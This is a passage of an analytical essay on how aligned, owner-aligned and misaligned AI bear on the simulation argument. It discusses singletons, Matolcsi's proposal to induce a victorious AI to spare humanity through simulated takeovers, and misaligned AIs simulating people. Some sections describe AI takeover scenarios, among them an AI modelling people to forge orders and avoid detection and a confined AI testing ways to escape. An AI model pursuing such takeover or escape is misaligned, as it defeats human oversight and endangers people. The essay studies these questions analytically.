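Bostrom's demand that a civilization enforce its moral ban everywhere is very strict. Suppose one civilization in ten matures, and the inhabitants of each mature one would otherwise run a million ancestor-simulations. To keep the simulated share of observers below 1 percent, the ban has to stop all but one in ten million of these simulations.

No human government could enforce a law that well. Police and courts mostly act after an offense, which is too late when the offense takes a fraction of a second. Officials can also be bribed, and offenders can move abroad or, in a spacefaring civilization, to another star.

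A *singleton* would have a much better chance. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent colonies existed in space, but a friendly superintelligent machine would if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine could inspect every large program before it ran, or control the manufacture of every large computer, and so prevent the offense instead of punishing it.

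The inhabitants might hardly notice the ban. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave people to pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It would have to monitor large computers closely, but it would not have to control people's lives. The ban could also last, because Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if its security technology prevented internal challenges. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a more recent version of the idea, in which decision-makers would write a constitution, align an artificial general intelligence to enforce it, and give the AI the power to do so.

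A singleton can enforce a ban only within its own domain, and Bostrom notes that the universe could contain many singletons too far apart to affect one another. A ban in our own civilization would therefore do almost nothing to f_I. Lowering f_I enough would require nearly every other mature civilization to have a singleton with the same objection. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that likelihood is far too low here, since even effective bans in 99 out of 100 mature civilizations would leave f_I too high.

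Saad's estimates suggest that a ban is far from a safe prediction even for one civilization. If large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he puts the probability that nobody runs them in large numbers at about 25 percent. This includes about 5 percent for a ban that humans enforce universally and about 15 percent for AIs that have escaped human control and choose not to run them. These are one philosopher's guesses about our own future, and they cover many kinds of simulated societies, so they do not translate directly into a value for f_I. If only 25 percent of mature civilizations abstained, the second disjunct would be false. It could be true only if whatever led one civilization to abstain also led almost all the others to abstain.

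### The rules that people propose today

A singleton enforces whatever rule its makers give it. Several people and organizations have recently proposed limits on creating or recognizing digital minds, but few of the proposals resemble the moral case against ancestor-simulations.

The closest proposal to such a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. According to the post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes legal personhood for AI systems and says developers should not design systems that deserve it. The post interprets this as a call to avoid building sentient AI, since a sentient system would presumably deserve personhood. A society that applied the principle to simulated humans would run no ancestor-simulations. But the post suggests that the likely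 motive is to stop companies from using AIs as liability shields, which gives little reason to forbid a private simulation that makes no contracts and harms nobody outside it.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should build AI for people and not "to be a person". According to *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025), he is concerned about AI that *seems* conscious, and he sees "zero evidence" that today's systems actually are. Robert Long has challenged that claim. A rule against AI that misleads people by seeming conscious would not cover ancestor-simulations, because their inhabitants need never talk to anyone outside.

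Some proposed laws could even make it easier to simulate people who suffer. *Digital minds governance* describes bills in several US states that would deny AI systems rights and legal personhood, and in some cases declare that AI systems cannot be conscious. A singleton that enforced such a declaration would in effect be using a nonperson predicate that returns 0 for every program. It would have no moral objection to any simulation, whatever happened to the people inside. Almost all the experts interviewed for the paper thought it too early to legislate on digital minds.

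People might be able to agree on a rule without agreeing about consciousness. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope’s Encyclical on AI* describes work by Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who argue that ongoing public deliberation can build a consensus on how to treat AI among people who still disagree about whether it is conscious. The same process might produce a ban on ancestor-simulations, or it might equally produce a compromise that lets people run them under license. Licensing a simulation would not reduce the number of observers in it.

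### One moral rule or many owners

Alignment can also mean that an AI does what its owner wants. In that case, a billion people might each have a perfectly aligned AI without any common rule binding them. If an owner asked for a replay of the Napoleonic wars with conscious soldiers, the AI would carry out the request, and a better aligned AI would do so more faithfully.

People who would ask for such simulations are easy to find. Lyons reports that fellow transhumanists have told him they might run a simulation to see where different choices in their own lives would have led. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about nonperson predicates predicted that once AIs can write fiction, some unscrupulous editors will want them to torture virtual people, because many readers find a descent into hell more interesting than a happy family.

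These owners are the wealthy, independent agents whom Bostrom's corollary rules out. Good taste alone could hardly keep them all from running simulations. Suppose each mature civilization has a billion owners with enough computing power, and each decides independently. For 99 in 100 civilizations to have no owner who runs ancestor-simulations, each owner's chance of running them would have to be at most about one in 100 billion. Even then, f_I would be one in 100, much too high for the second disjunct.

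The two kinds of alignment can coexist. Each AI might serve its owner within limits that a singleton enforces, and those limits would then determine f_I, however much the owners' wishes varied. But the singleton could be aligned to its inhabitants' wishes instead of a fixed rule. Bostrom allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals, and the ban would then last only as long as they wanted it.

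The second disjunct of the simulation argument is the claim that advanced civilizations are very unlikely to run many ancestor-simulations. Aligning AI to its owners' wishes counts against this claim, because any owner who wanted to run such simulations would have a capable AI to help. Aligning AI to a shared moral rule supports the claim only if the rule condemns ancestor-simulations and the AI controls all the computers that could run them. An equally powerful AI whose makers thought that simulating people could do some good would run the simulations itself.

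## An aligned civilization that simulates AI takeovers to change how they end

A civilization that has aligned its AI might simulate AI takeovers to save people in civilizations that failed to align theirs. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, David Matolcsi proposes that such a civilization use some of its resources to simulate societies that are about to lose control of their AI, and to reward the simulated AI if it lets the humans live. A real AI that had just taken over a planet could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare the humans in the hope of a reward.

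### The terms of the offer

The simulations start when a society is on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. They have to fool an AI that is clever enough to take over its world but has not yet had time to build anything much cleverer. Matolcsi expects that computers can run simulations this convincing. If they can't, he suggests the civilization could set aside real planets where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots watch. A false sky would hide what the civilization is doing with the other stars.

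When a misaligned AI takes over inside the simulation, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must:

1. stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave the humans unharmed;
2. rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years;
3. do this before it becomes much more intelligent or learns much more about the world.

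If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves, check its work and give it 10 planets in the real universe, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. They reduce this reward for every person it killed on the way to power, but still give it two planets if it leaves only part of the population alive and free. If it harms people needlessly, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, they stop it, and it can expect at most a computer to run on.

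The plan depends on the third condition. An AI that waited until it could recognize base reality would no longer have any reason to spare the people there. If it binds itself while still ignorant, the people on Earth will be safe even if it later becomes certain that there are no simulators and conquers the rest of the universe.

### When the AI should accept

Suppose the AI wants paperclips, and ten planets are worth exactly ten times as much to it as one. Let s be its probability that it is in a simulation that pays, and b its probability that it is in base reality. If it spares humanity, it gains 10 planets in the first case and loses one, the Earth, in the second. It should therefore spare humanity when

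10s > b

If these are the only two possibilities, b = 1 − s, and the condition becomes s > 1/11. An AI that gives the simulation hypothesis a 10 percent chance should accept. If it also thinks it might be in a simulation whose owners don't care what it does, the threshold for s can be lower, because only the ratio of s to b matters. For example, if s is 5 percent, b is 30 percent and indifferent simulators account for the rest, the AI should still accept.

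How large s is depends on how often civilizations succeed. Let p be the share of civilizations like ours that align their AI, and assume that a misaligned AI takes over in all the others. Each successful civilization runs n simulations and offers k planets in each. For every 1 − p real takeovers there are then np simulated ones, so s/b = np/(1 − p), and the AI should accept when

kn > (1 − p)/p

The product kn is the total that a successful civilization offers. A million simulations that each offer 10 planets have the same effect on this AI as one simulation that offers 10 million. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes expected resources. He still prefers many simulations, because he doubts that the first AI to take over will reason this consistently. A less consistent AI may be influenced more by the number of copies of its situation than by the size of the reward.

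Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4 mailing list in 2007, and to a short passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on *anthropic capture*. Bostrom uses this term for when an AI thinks it may be in a simulation and adjusts its behavior to suit the supposed simulators.

A false belief in those simulators could restrain an AI even in a universe with no simulations. Under a 2026 proposal called Simulation Theology, developers would deliberately give AIs such a belief. That might protect people, but it would not change f_I, the fraction of mature civilizations that run ancestor-simulations. Matolcsi instead wants somebody to run the simulations, so that the AI has a good reason to believe in them.

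### Whether enough civilizations succeed

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known critic of such schemes. He had argued before Matolcsi's post that no clever use of decision theory would persuade a superintelligence to be kind, and he debated Matolcsi's version at length in the comments.

His first objection is that successful civilizations may be too rare to offer enough in exchange. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches where different things happen. Someone may give humanity a 20 percent chance of surviving because they don't know the outcome, but that doesn't mean humanity survives in 20 percent of the branches. The outcome may already be almost completely settled, even though nobody knows which way. If survival would take 75 coincidences, each with even odds, humanity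 survives in a fraction 2^-75 of the branches, or about 3 in 10^23. The survivors could then hardly obtain a single star for humanity in the other branches, even if they gave up everything they had.

The formula for kn shows how much the answer depends on p.

| Share of civilizations that align their AI (p) | Total that each must offer to save one planet elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than 1 planet |
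| 1 in 1,000 | more than 999 planets |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets |
| 1 in 2^75 | about 4 × 10^22 planets |

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Matolcsi cites, estimates that three galaxies pass out of reach every year, and that this is one five-billionth of the total. About 15 billion galaxies are therefore within reach, containing some 10^21 stars if each galaxy has 100 billion. A civilization that owned all of them could easily give up a billion planets, but 4 × 10^22 would be about 25 planets for every star.

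Matolcsi replies that the civilizations running the simulations don't have to have branched off from ours today. They only have to resemble us closely enough that our interest in the scheme is evidence of theirs, so he would include civilizations that split from ours 200 years ago. He also argues that Soares can't consistently believe in odds like 2^-75, because someone who did would save more lives by buying bed nets against malaria than by working on AI safety. Another commenter makes this objection more precise by noting that tiny quantum events can determine which child a couple conceives. If one particular researcher's existence lowers the chance of a takeover by even one in 10 billion, a few such events have changed that chance by far more than 2^-75.

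Soares granted much of this for branches that split off decades ago. He thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could begin 50 years back, since they could change who was born. But he thought the survivors in branches that split off even earlier, though more numerous, would be less like us, have less reason to care about us in particular, and have too many other doomed populations to rescue. He also thought the survivors most like us were too few to rescue us.

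Some commenters therefore turned to a kind of insurance between civilizations. No civilization knows in advance whether it will manage its own AI, so each might agree to rescue the others if it succeeds. One commenter supposed that evolved species end up with 1 percent of all resources and spend a millionth of that on rescues, or one part in 100 million of the total. Soares compared this to asking healthy people to share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor in his throat. They might help him out of charity, but a sensible insurer would examine him first. The commenter answered that everyone would have wanted the policy before they knew their own condition. This works only if the successful civilizations' values lead them to honor agreements they would have made before knowing their own outcome.

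### Whether the survivors know what to offer

Misaligned AIs could want very different things. Soares pointed out that if humanity survives in 1 percent of branches, perhaps another 1 percent fill up with paperclips, 1 percent with giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would not know which AI killed their counterparts, so they would not know what to offer it.

Matolcsi thinks this objection doesn't apply to the version with simulations, because the simulators create an AI, see what it wants, and offer that. They don't need to reproduce any particular AI that exists elsewhere. A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to describe a misaligned AI, there are 2^100 kinds, about 10^30, and no civilization could give them all what they want. Matolcsi replied that each successful civilization can simulate a random sample of AIs. If the sampling is accurate, each kind is as common among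 the simulated AIs as among the real ones, so every AI faces the same odds of being in a simulation as if there were only one kind.

Soares doubted that the simulators could sample AIs accurately enough. They may consider a much wider range of AIs plausible than physics actually produces, just as a person's guess about the positions of molecules in a room covers far more arrangements than could have developed from the gas's actual starting point. An AI that really existed would then be very unusual among the AIs they simulate. Matolcsi replied that the AI can't judge this any better than the simulators can. Unless it can see some difference between AIs that arise naturally and those that simulators invent, it has no reason to think it is one of the natural ones.

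After many rounds of debate, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges would side with him. While the two were settling the terms, Soares conceded that an AI should take the deal as long as the simulation is convincing and the AI can't tell whether it is in one. He also withdrew his claim that the simulators' poor sampling would ruin the trade.

Soares did not concede that simulations were necessary. If simulators can find a planet where an AI has just defeated its makers, they could introduce themselves and buy the makers from it. The AI would get the same payment, and the buyers would not have to conceal themselves behind a simulation. He thinks the most likely rescue for humanity is a sale of this kind to aliens, who might keep us for reasons of their own, so he expects the result to be strange and not especially nice. A civilization that bought doomed populations could be as generous as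 Matolcsi hopes without running any ancestor-simulations. Matolcsi would still run some, because an AI that saw no friendly aliens within reach would not expect a buyer but could still suspect that it was in a simulation.

### Whether the survivors would pay

A civilization with enough planets to make this trade may prefer to use them in other ways. Soares guesses that one large universe is worth more than twice as much to its inhabitants as two universes half the size, so they would lose more at home than they saved elsewhere. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it is, would also refuse to give up ten planets for one.

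Matolcsi admits that the scheme is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he expects enough other people to feel the same way. The whole civilization wouldn't have to agree, because if the universe is divided among the people who were alive at the transition, he estimates that fewer than a hundred of them could provide the resources for some versions of the scheme. He adds that a future in which nobody is willing or allowed to do so would not sound very glorious.

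As with Bostrom's historians and artists, a few willing people would be enough to get simulations run. Most people alive today would recognize their wish to change how AI takeovers end as decent.

People may well change their minds about the scheme, because those who want it now are afraid of dying, and those who would have to give up resources for it will have survived. Wei Dai argued in the comments that nobody today can bind their future self. He compared this to a child who vows to spend any fortune he makes on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the promise if it cost him only one part in 100 million of the fortune. Dai replied that such a fraction matters little to people now because they soon run out of good uses for money, but that future utilitarians would always have another use for a planet.

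The AI also has to allow for broken promises. If it thinks that only half of the successful civilizations will keep theirs, the offer has to be twice as large, which makes little difference when a civilization can easily spare the planets. It would matter a great deal if successful civilizations hardly ever kept their promises, and no one can check in advance whether they will.

Matolcsi had said he would report within two weeks whether anyone had found a serious flaw in the plan. In his follow-up, he kept the plan but weakened the commitment. He agreed with a commenter that nobody should promise specific actions yet, because trading with parties you can't communicate with may lead to blackmail that nobody yet understands. If humanity succeeds and he lives to see it, he still intends to remember how frightening the present was.

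### Rival simulators and the price of delay

Other simulators could make a different offer. Suppose the AI has a probability r of being in a simulation whose owners pay R planets to an AI that uses the Earth as efficiently as possible and ignores the humans. It should then spare humanity only when

10s > b + rR

Matolcsi admits that the number of possible simulators could leave the AI radically uncertain about what any of them want. He thinks this unlikely, because descendants of people like us are the most obvious candidates to be interested in a planet like ours. (Misaligned AIs may have an interest in it as well, since they might want to predict their rivals.)

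A commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own. Suppose one civilization in 100 succeeds and runs 1,000 simulations. If the other 99 have AIs that run about 1,000 each, a newly victorious AI has only a 1 percent chance of being in a human-run simulation. This doesn't change its decision if the AIs' simulations offer no rewards, because they reduce s and b in the same proportion, and 10s remains about 100 times as large as b. The decision would change only if the AIs running simulations rewarded newly victorious AIs for not sparing anyone. Matolcsi doubts that they would offer more than humans, because some people would give many planets to save the Earth, while an AI with no special interest in the Earth would value it at exactly one planet.

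*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) extends the idea to simulators far stranger than our descendants. Any agent about to decide the fate of its universe may be undergoing a test of kindness, run by beings outside the mathematics and logic it knows. The reward might be a googolplex times more paperclips, so even a tiny s would be enough. But equally strange beings might reward cruelty, and their rewards would belong in rR. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem by using simulators whose wishes an AI could plausibly guess from human writing, including his own post.

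Rivals are a greater danger to Matolcsi's most ambitious suggestion, which concerns an AI that only wants to survive or to protect its reward signal. He would guarantee its survival if it handed the world over to an aligned successor, give it a 50 percent chance if it merely spared the humans, and at most 25 percent if it did neither. But an AI that cares this much about where its copies are would respond to anyone who simulated it, and Matolcsi agreed in the comments that this part was less likely to work than he had thought. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a February 2026 post that links to his, discusses whether AIs that seek reward would respond to such offers. If they do, developers would have to worry about everyone who might someday own enough computers to make those AIs an offer.

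An AI that spares humanity may also give up much more than one planet. The fastest way to launch probes to other galaxies might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so leaving it habitable could delay the AI by a year. On Ord's figures, a year's delay would put three galaxies out of reach. If hostile aliens are expanding toward us, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in 100 million of everything within reach. He thinks people would readily set aside one part in 10 million as compensation.

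That offer is ten times the loss, but it works only if p is more than 1/11, because the total offer has to exceed the loss multiplied by (1 − p)/p. When the AI had to give up only a single planet, the scheme could work even if just one civilization in a billion succeeded. With the loss from a year's delay, about one in eleven must succeed. If there are no such aliens, the loss is only one part in five billion, and one success in about 500 is enough. The loss would also be smaller for an AI that could easily build its factories on Mars.

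Even an AI that accepts the offer might kill a great many people first. If destroying a country made it more likely to win control of the world, losing a few planets from its reward would not deter it. An AI might also dismiss the argument, as many shrewd politicians would. Matolcsi claims only that the scheme is a reason to doubt confident predictions that a misaligned AI will kill literally everyone, not that it makes anyone safe.

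### Raising the dead and choosing a successor

Aligned civilizations might have other humane reasons to simulate people. Alexey Turchin, who co-wrote *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, has proposed that a benevolent AI could bring back the dead by simulating the past. A faithful enough simulation of the twentieth century would contain the people who lived in it, and the simulators could move each of them to a better world at the moment of death. In this proposal, compassion is the reason to recreate our history, whereas Pearce argues that no compassionate posthuman would do so.

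If one replay were enough, the effect on the number of simulated observers would be modest. Simulated people would be half of all observers with human-type experiences if every mature civilization ran exactly one replay and no other simulations, and only 9 percent if one civilization in ten did. But most people have left too few traces for anyone to reconstruct them. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested generating minds at random instead. If a person takes *a* bits to describe, a random mind has a 2^-a chance of being that person, which is far too small for one civilization to rely on. However, if about 2^a branches of the universe each try once, about one of them will succeed, so together they could restore everybody. Nearly all the minds produced would match nobody their own branch had lost, but they would still be observers. A civilization that tried this on a large scale could therefore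 create far more simulated people than ever lived in its past.

Turchin has also proposed a way to relieve suffering that has already happened. It assumes that an exact copy of a person is that person. If an AI takes someone in agony and creates many copies of them as they would be a moment later, but without the pain, that person should expect to find themselves to be one of the copies. If the original and the copies are instead different people, the original's pain goes on as before. The scheme would also add less to the count than simulating whole lives would, because it needs only a moment from each person.

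In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested simulating civilizations to find one that deserves to inherit the future. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023), an essay written with the help of language models, discusses his thought experiment. In it, humans simulate evolution repeatedly until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own. They test whether that civilization is "nice" and, if it is, give it control of their world.

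Humans who run this test can't rule out that somebody is testing them in the same way, and the testers might check whether they share power with the civilization they have simulated. Every civilization in a chain of nested simulations would then have a reason to be generous to the one below it. Christiano thinks this makes generosity attractive even to agents who care only about what their own actions cause. He also notes that simulating whole civilizations takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the humans might find simpler ways to predict whether a civilization would cooperate, simulate fewer inhabitants, or stop each run before the inhabitants could start simulations of their own.

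It is unclear how much this adds to f_I. Christiano treats a good but unaligned successor as a second-best plan, and would still prefer to align the AI because that keeps every option open. A civilization that has aligned its AI no longer needs to search for a successor. The simulated creatures would also have evolved separately, and if they were very unlike humans, they would not count as human-type observers. The people most likely to want the test are those with plenty of computing power but no reliable way to align an AI.

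### The cost to the simulated people

A simulated takeover is frightening for the people inside it, and some of them may die before the simulators step in. Matolcsi proposes that every being the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to have no experiences, or to be played by volunteers from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice either trick, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly were eventually grateful.

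Simulated people without experiences may be hard to make. On the simulation argument's assumptions, they would have to be cruder than detailed copies of human brains, and an AI that scanned them might see the difference. Volunteers avoid this problem, but they are observers like us only if they give up their memories during the simulation, because otherwise they know they are in one.

The simulators' moral limits can also let an AI work out that it isn't in a simulation. Matolcsi accepts that the simulated AI may be conscious, because if simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it was in base reality and could do as it pleased. He sees a similar gap in his own rule. An AI that was permanently miserable, and would never be glad to exist, could infer that no humane civilization had made it, and might therefore kill everyone. He would rather leave this gap than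 create such an AI in a simulation.

The number of people exposed depends on how the civilization divides up the planets it offers. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed, each offers 10 million planets in total, and each simulation contains eight billion conscious people. By Bostrom's accounting, each simulation is then 8 percent of an ancestor-simulation.

| How a successful civilization makes its offer | Simulated Earths for each real one at risk | Observers who live in simulations |
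|---|---|---|
| One million simulations that pay 10 planets each | 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% |
| One simulation that pays 10 million planets | 1 | 4% |
| Any number of simulations without conscious humans | none with conscious people | 0% |

An AI that adds up expected planets would respond to all three in the same way. A civilization that cared about the simulated people would therefore choose the last option if it could, and otherwise run very few simulations with large prizes. One commenter suggested that it might not need even those, because it could predict what such an AI would do without simulating anybody. The reason to run a million simulations would be to influence AIs that are more easily influenced by the number of copies. To do that, the civilization would have to put a million populations through a takeover for every one it hoped to save.

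An aligned AI that forbids simulating people who suffer would refuse to run these simulations, and might refuse to run even one. Matolcsi's civilization would run them, provided that everyone simulated was eventually glad to have lived. Both care about human welfare, so we cannot tell from a successor's alignment alone whether it will run ancestor-simulations. That depends on whether its makers thought it acceptable to endanger some people to rescue others, and on whether they had found a way to run the simulations without conscious people in them.

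## A misaligned AI with no interest in people for their own sake

A misaligned optimizer, such as an AI that wants only paperclips, would neither ban ancestor-simulations out of pity nor run them to rescue anyone. But it could still have a use for simulating people, even though it doesn't care about them. In most accounts of AI takeover, the AI kills people because they are in its way or because it can use their atoms. If such an AI had no reason to simulate people afterwards, AI takeover would be a strong reason to believe the second disjunct.

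### Why intelligence would not make it care

In principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) calls this the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be extremely good at all three, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

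In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He argues for this using both theoretical agents such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody could build, and physically possible agents.

Pearce's view that empathy is part of intelligence conflicts with the thesis. Bostrom gives several answers to objections of this kind. David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so an AI could believe that suffering is bad and do nothing about it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a stronger desire could override them. An AI might also be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

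Some critics still think that objective moral facts, if there are any, would constrain what a superintelligence wants. Even if these critics are right, superintelligences might simulate us unless all of them conclude that creating a human race is wrong, and Pearce and Bostrom disagree about whether it is.

An indifferent AI is also unlikely to become compassionate later. A paperclip maximizer would expect to make fewer paperclips if it started caring about people, so it has a reason to prevent that change. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. He notes exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

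### What it would want anyway

Bostrom's second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will seek them. His examples include survival, better technology and more resources. Agents also tend to want information, which is the main reason an indifferent AI might simulate people.

Bostrom gives the standard definition of what a piece of information is worth. If U measures how well the agent achieves its goal, the value of the information is

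V = E[U with the information] − E[U without it]

where E stands for the expected value when the agent makes the best decision it can. Information that will never change any of the agent's decisions has a value of zero. (This assumes that the agent doesn't want knowledge for its own sake. An AI whose final goal was to know everything about history would be a different case.)

Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether to simulate a city. It compares V, the simulation's value measured in paperclips, with the number of paperclips it could make from the same matter and energy. Neither the suffering nor the happiness of the simulated residents counts in this comparison. Their suffering therefore gives the AI no reason to refuse, and it has no reason to simulate them unless it needs to find something out.

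*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how this indifference could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. Pain may be the simplest way to steer an agent's behavior, since evolution arrived at it. A superintelligence that built worker programs might give them something like pain if that made them work better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such risks *incidental*, meaning that the suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some large-scale goal. These workers might be conscious, but there is no reason to expect them to have childhoods, jobs and toothaches, so they would not count as human-type observers.

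An indifferent AI would also stop using conscious minds as soon as something else worked better. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they are an efficient way to produce meat, and people might abandon them if growing meat from cells became cheaper. If a misaligned AI simulated people, it would likewise do so because it was efficient.

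### A test for when it would simulate people

It follows that a misaligned optimizer would simulate human-type observers only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The result serves its goal by more than the simulation costs.
2. No cheaper method gives the same result.
3. The method involves conscious people, and not mere models of how people behave.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Anyone who wants to save computing power will leave out detail, but on the simulation argument's assumptions, a simulated person is guaranteed to be conscious only if the simulation is detailed enough. For example, a program that predicts an election may need only a few facts about each voter and may not have to simulate their neurons.

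Saad gives a reason to think superintelligences would still run simulations of some kind. They will have limited computing power, and even they could not predict the exact course of a society from fundamental physics, so they will need to approximate, and simulation is often a good way to do that. This makes it more likely that the AI would simulate societies, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants would be conscious. Saad expects most large-scale social simulations to contain no conscious minds, even in futures where simulated minds outnumber humans.

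An indifferent AI would not give up accuracy to avoid running conscious models, though an aligned one might. If the accurate model of a person that needed the least computation happened to be conscious, the indifferent AI would use it. The third condition therefore depends on facts about consciousness that nobody yet knows.

### Modeling people before and during a takeover

An AI that plans to overpower humanity has to predict what people will do. It may need to know whether a general will obey a forged order, or whether an engineer will notice that a data center is drawing too much power. Sotala and Gloor cite a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. Saad adds that an AI confined by its developers might use simulations to test ways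 of escaping.

This use easily meets the first condition, because one wrong prediction could ruin the AI's only chance, but it is more doubtful that it meets the second. Con artists deceive people without copying their brains, and before a takeover the AI would have billions of real people to study and talk to. To simulate a particular general's brain synapse by synapse, it would need a scan of that brain, which is hard to get without his cooperation. It could simulate generic human brains instead, but from these it would learn about people in general, and it could learn much of that from what people have written.

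Even if the AI does simulate people in full detail, it can use only the computers it has acquired. If these perform 10^21 operations per second, the speed of Drexler's sugar-cube design, they could run 100,000 minds in real time at 10^16 operations per second for each brain, which is within the range Bostrom cites. In a year, those minds would live through 100,000 years of experience. On Bostrom's figures, an ancestor-simulation contains five trillion years of experience, 50 million times as much.

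That comparison may understate the number of observers, because the AI could start each test with fresh copies. If it restarted every mind once an hour, it would create almost 900 million short-lived people in a year. Each would have memories of a whole life and no way of knowing that those memories were false. If we count people instead of years of experience, this is about 0.9 percent of an ancestor-simulation.

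The AI has the strongest reason to model people when it has the least hardware. Once it has planet-sized computers, human decisions no longer affect its plans, so V is close to zero. If it keeps some humans alive on a reserve, it may still want to predict them, but only well enough to run the reserve.

AIs with modest goals are an important exception. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use its spare resources to recount them indefinitely, because it has nothing better to do, even though each count is worth much less than the one before. It might also use idle computers to simulate how a hidden group of survivors could one day interfere with its paperclips. It doesn't need to look for a more efficient method, because it gives up nothing by running these simulations, whereas an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would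 lose some for each one it ran. Misaligned AIs that are easily satisfied could therefore simulate more people than insatiable ones would.

### Keeping records of people for trade

An AI that took over might also expect to meet other civilizations. Soares suggested that aliens might buy humans from the AI that had defeated humanity. If the AI thought this at all likely, it might preserve something to sell, such as genomes, libraries and scans of human brains. It could never recover these if it destroyed them, and keeping them would take few resources compared with those of a star.

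The trade works only if another civilization is within reach, wants humans, and can't get what it wants with fewer resources by simulating humans itself. Bostrom warns that we don't yet fully understand how the possible existence of other superintelligences would change what an AI has reason to do.

Even if the AI keeps records, they meet only the first two conditions. A stored brain scan has no experiences until it is run, just as a recording makes no sound until someone plays it. The AI would need to run a scan only to check that it worked or to show a buyer what it was selling. Suppose it scanned all eight billion people before it killed them, and later ran each scan for one day. Together, the scanned people would have about 22 million years of experience, even if the records lasted for billions of years.

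| Use | Simulated people | Share of an ancestor-simulation, by years of experience | Share of an ancestor-simulation, by number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minds that run for a year | 100,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a million |
| The same computers, with fresh copies every hour | about 900 million | 1 in 50 million | 0.9% |
| Eight billion scans that each run for a day | 8 billion | about 1 in 230,000 | 8% |

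If every civilization ended with an AI that restarted its models every hour and later tested all its scans, simulated people would still be only about 8 percent of all observers, even counting by number of people. None of these AIs would run a significant number of ancestor-simulations, so none would count as interested in them in Bostrom's sense.

A misaligned AI might still simulate people if it wanted to sell a complete history of humankind. Most of the 100 billion people who have lived died before anyone could scan them, so the AI might have to simulate that history to fill in the gaps. If every AI that took over did this once, simulated people would be about half of all observers. It seems more likely that the AI would sell the surviving evidence and let the buyer reconstruct the rest. A buyer might also run the scans for millions of years. Those simulated people would exist because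 of the buyer's values, so the buyer's civilization, not the AI's, should count toward f_I.

### Near misses

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. If an AI can have any goal, it can have the goal of filling a galaxy with simulated people from the past. How often AIs end up with such goals depends on how civilizations build them, and people who build AI usually try to give it goals they approve of. A failed attempt might still produce an AI with recognizably human goals.

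In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI whose alignment is slightly wrong, which he calls a near miss, could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. A paperclip maximizer has no special use for minds, but an AI with values close to human ones will probably fill its universe with them, and a small error in what it wants for them could ruin all their lives. Tomasik also argues that in some of these cases, promoting your values more successfully can make the future worse by those same values.

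A small mistake can reverse an AI's goal. Saad mentions an accident at OpenAI in which a flipped sign trained the language model GPT-2 to express negative sentiment while the developers were asleep. He worries that a superintelligence could similarly mistake its own subprograms' suffering for pleasure, or misjudge the point at which an experience becomes bad. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even a successfully aligned AI could cause suffering if the values it was aligned with did not prioritize preventing it.

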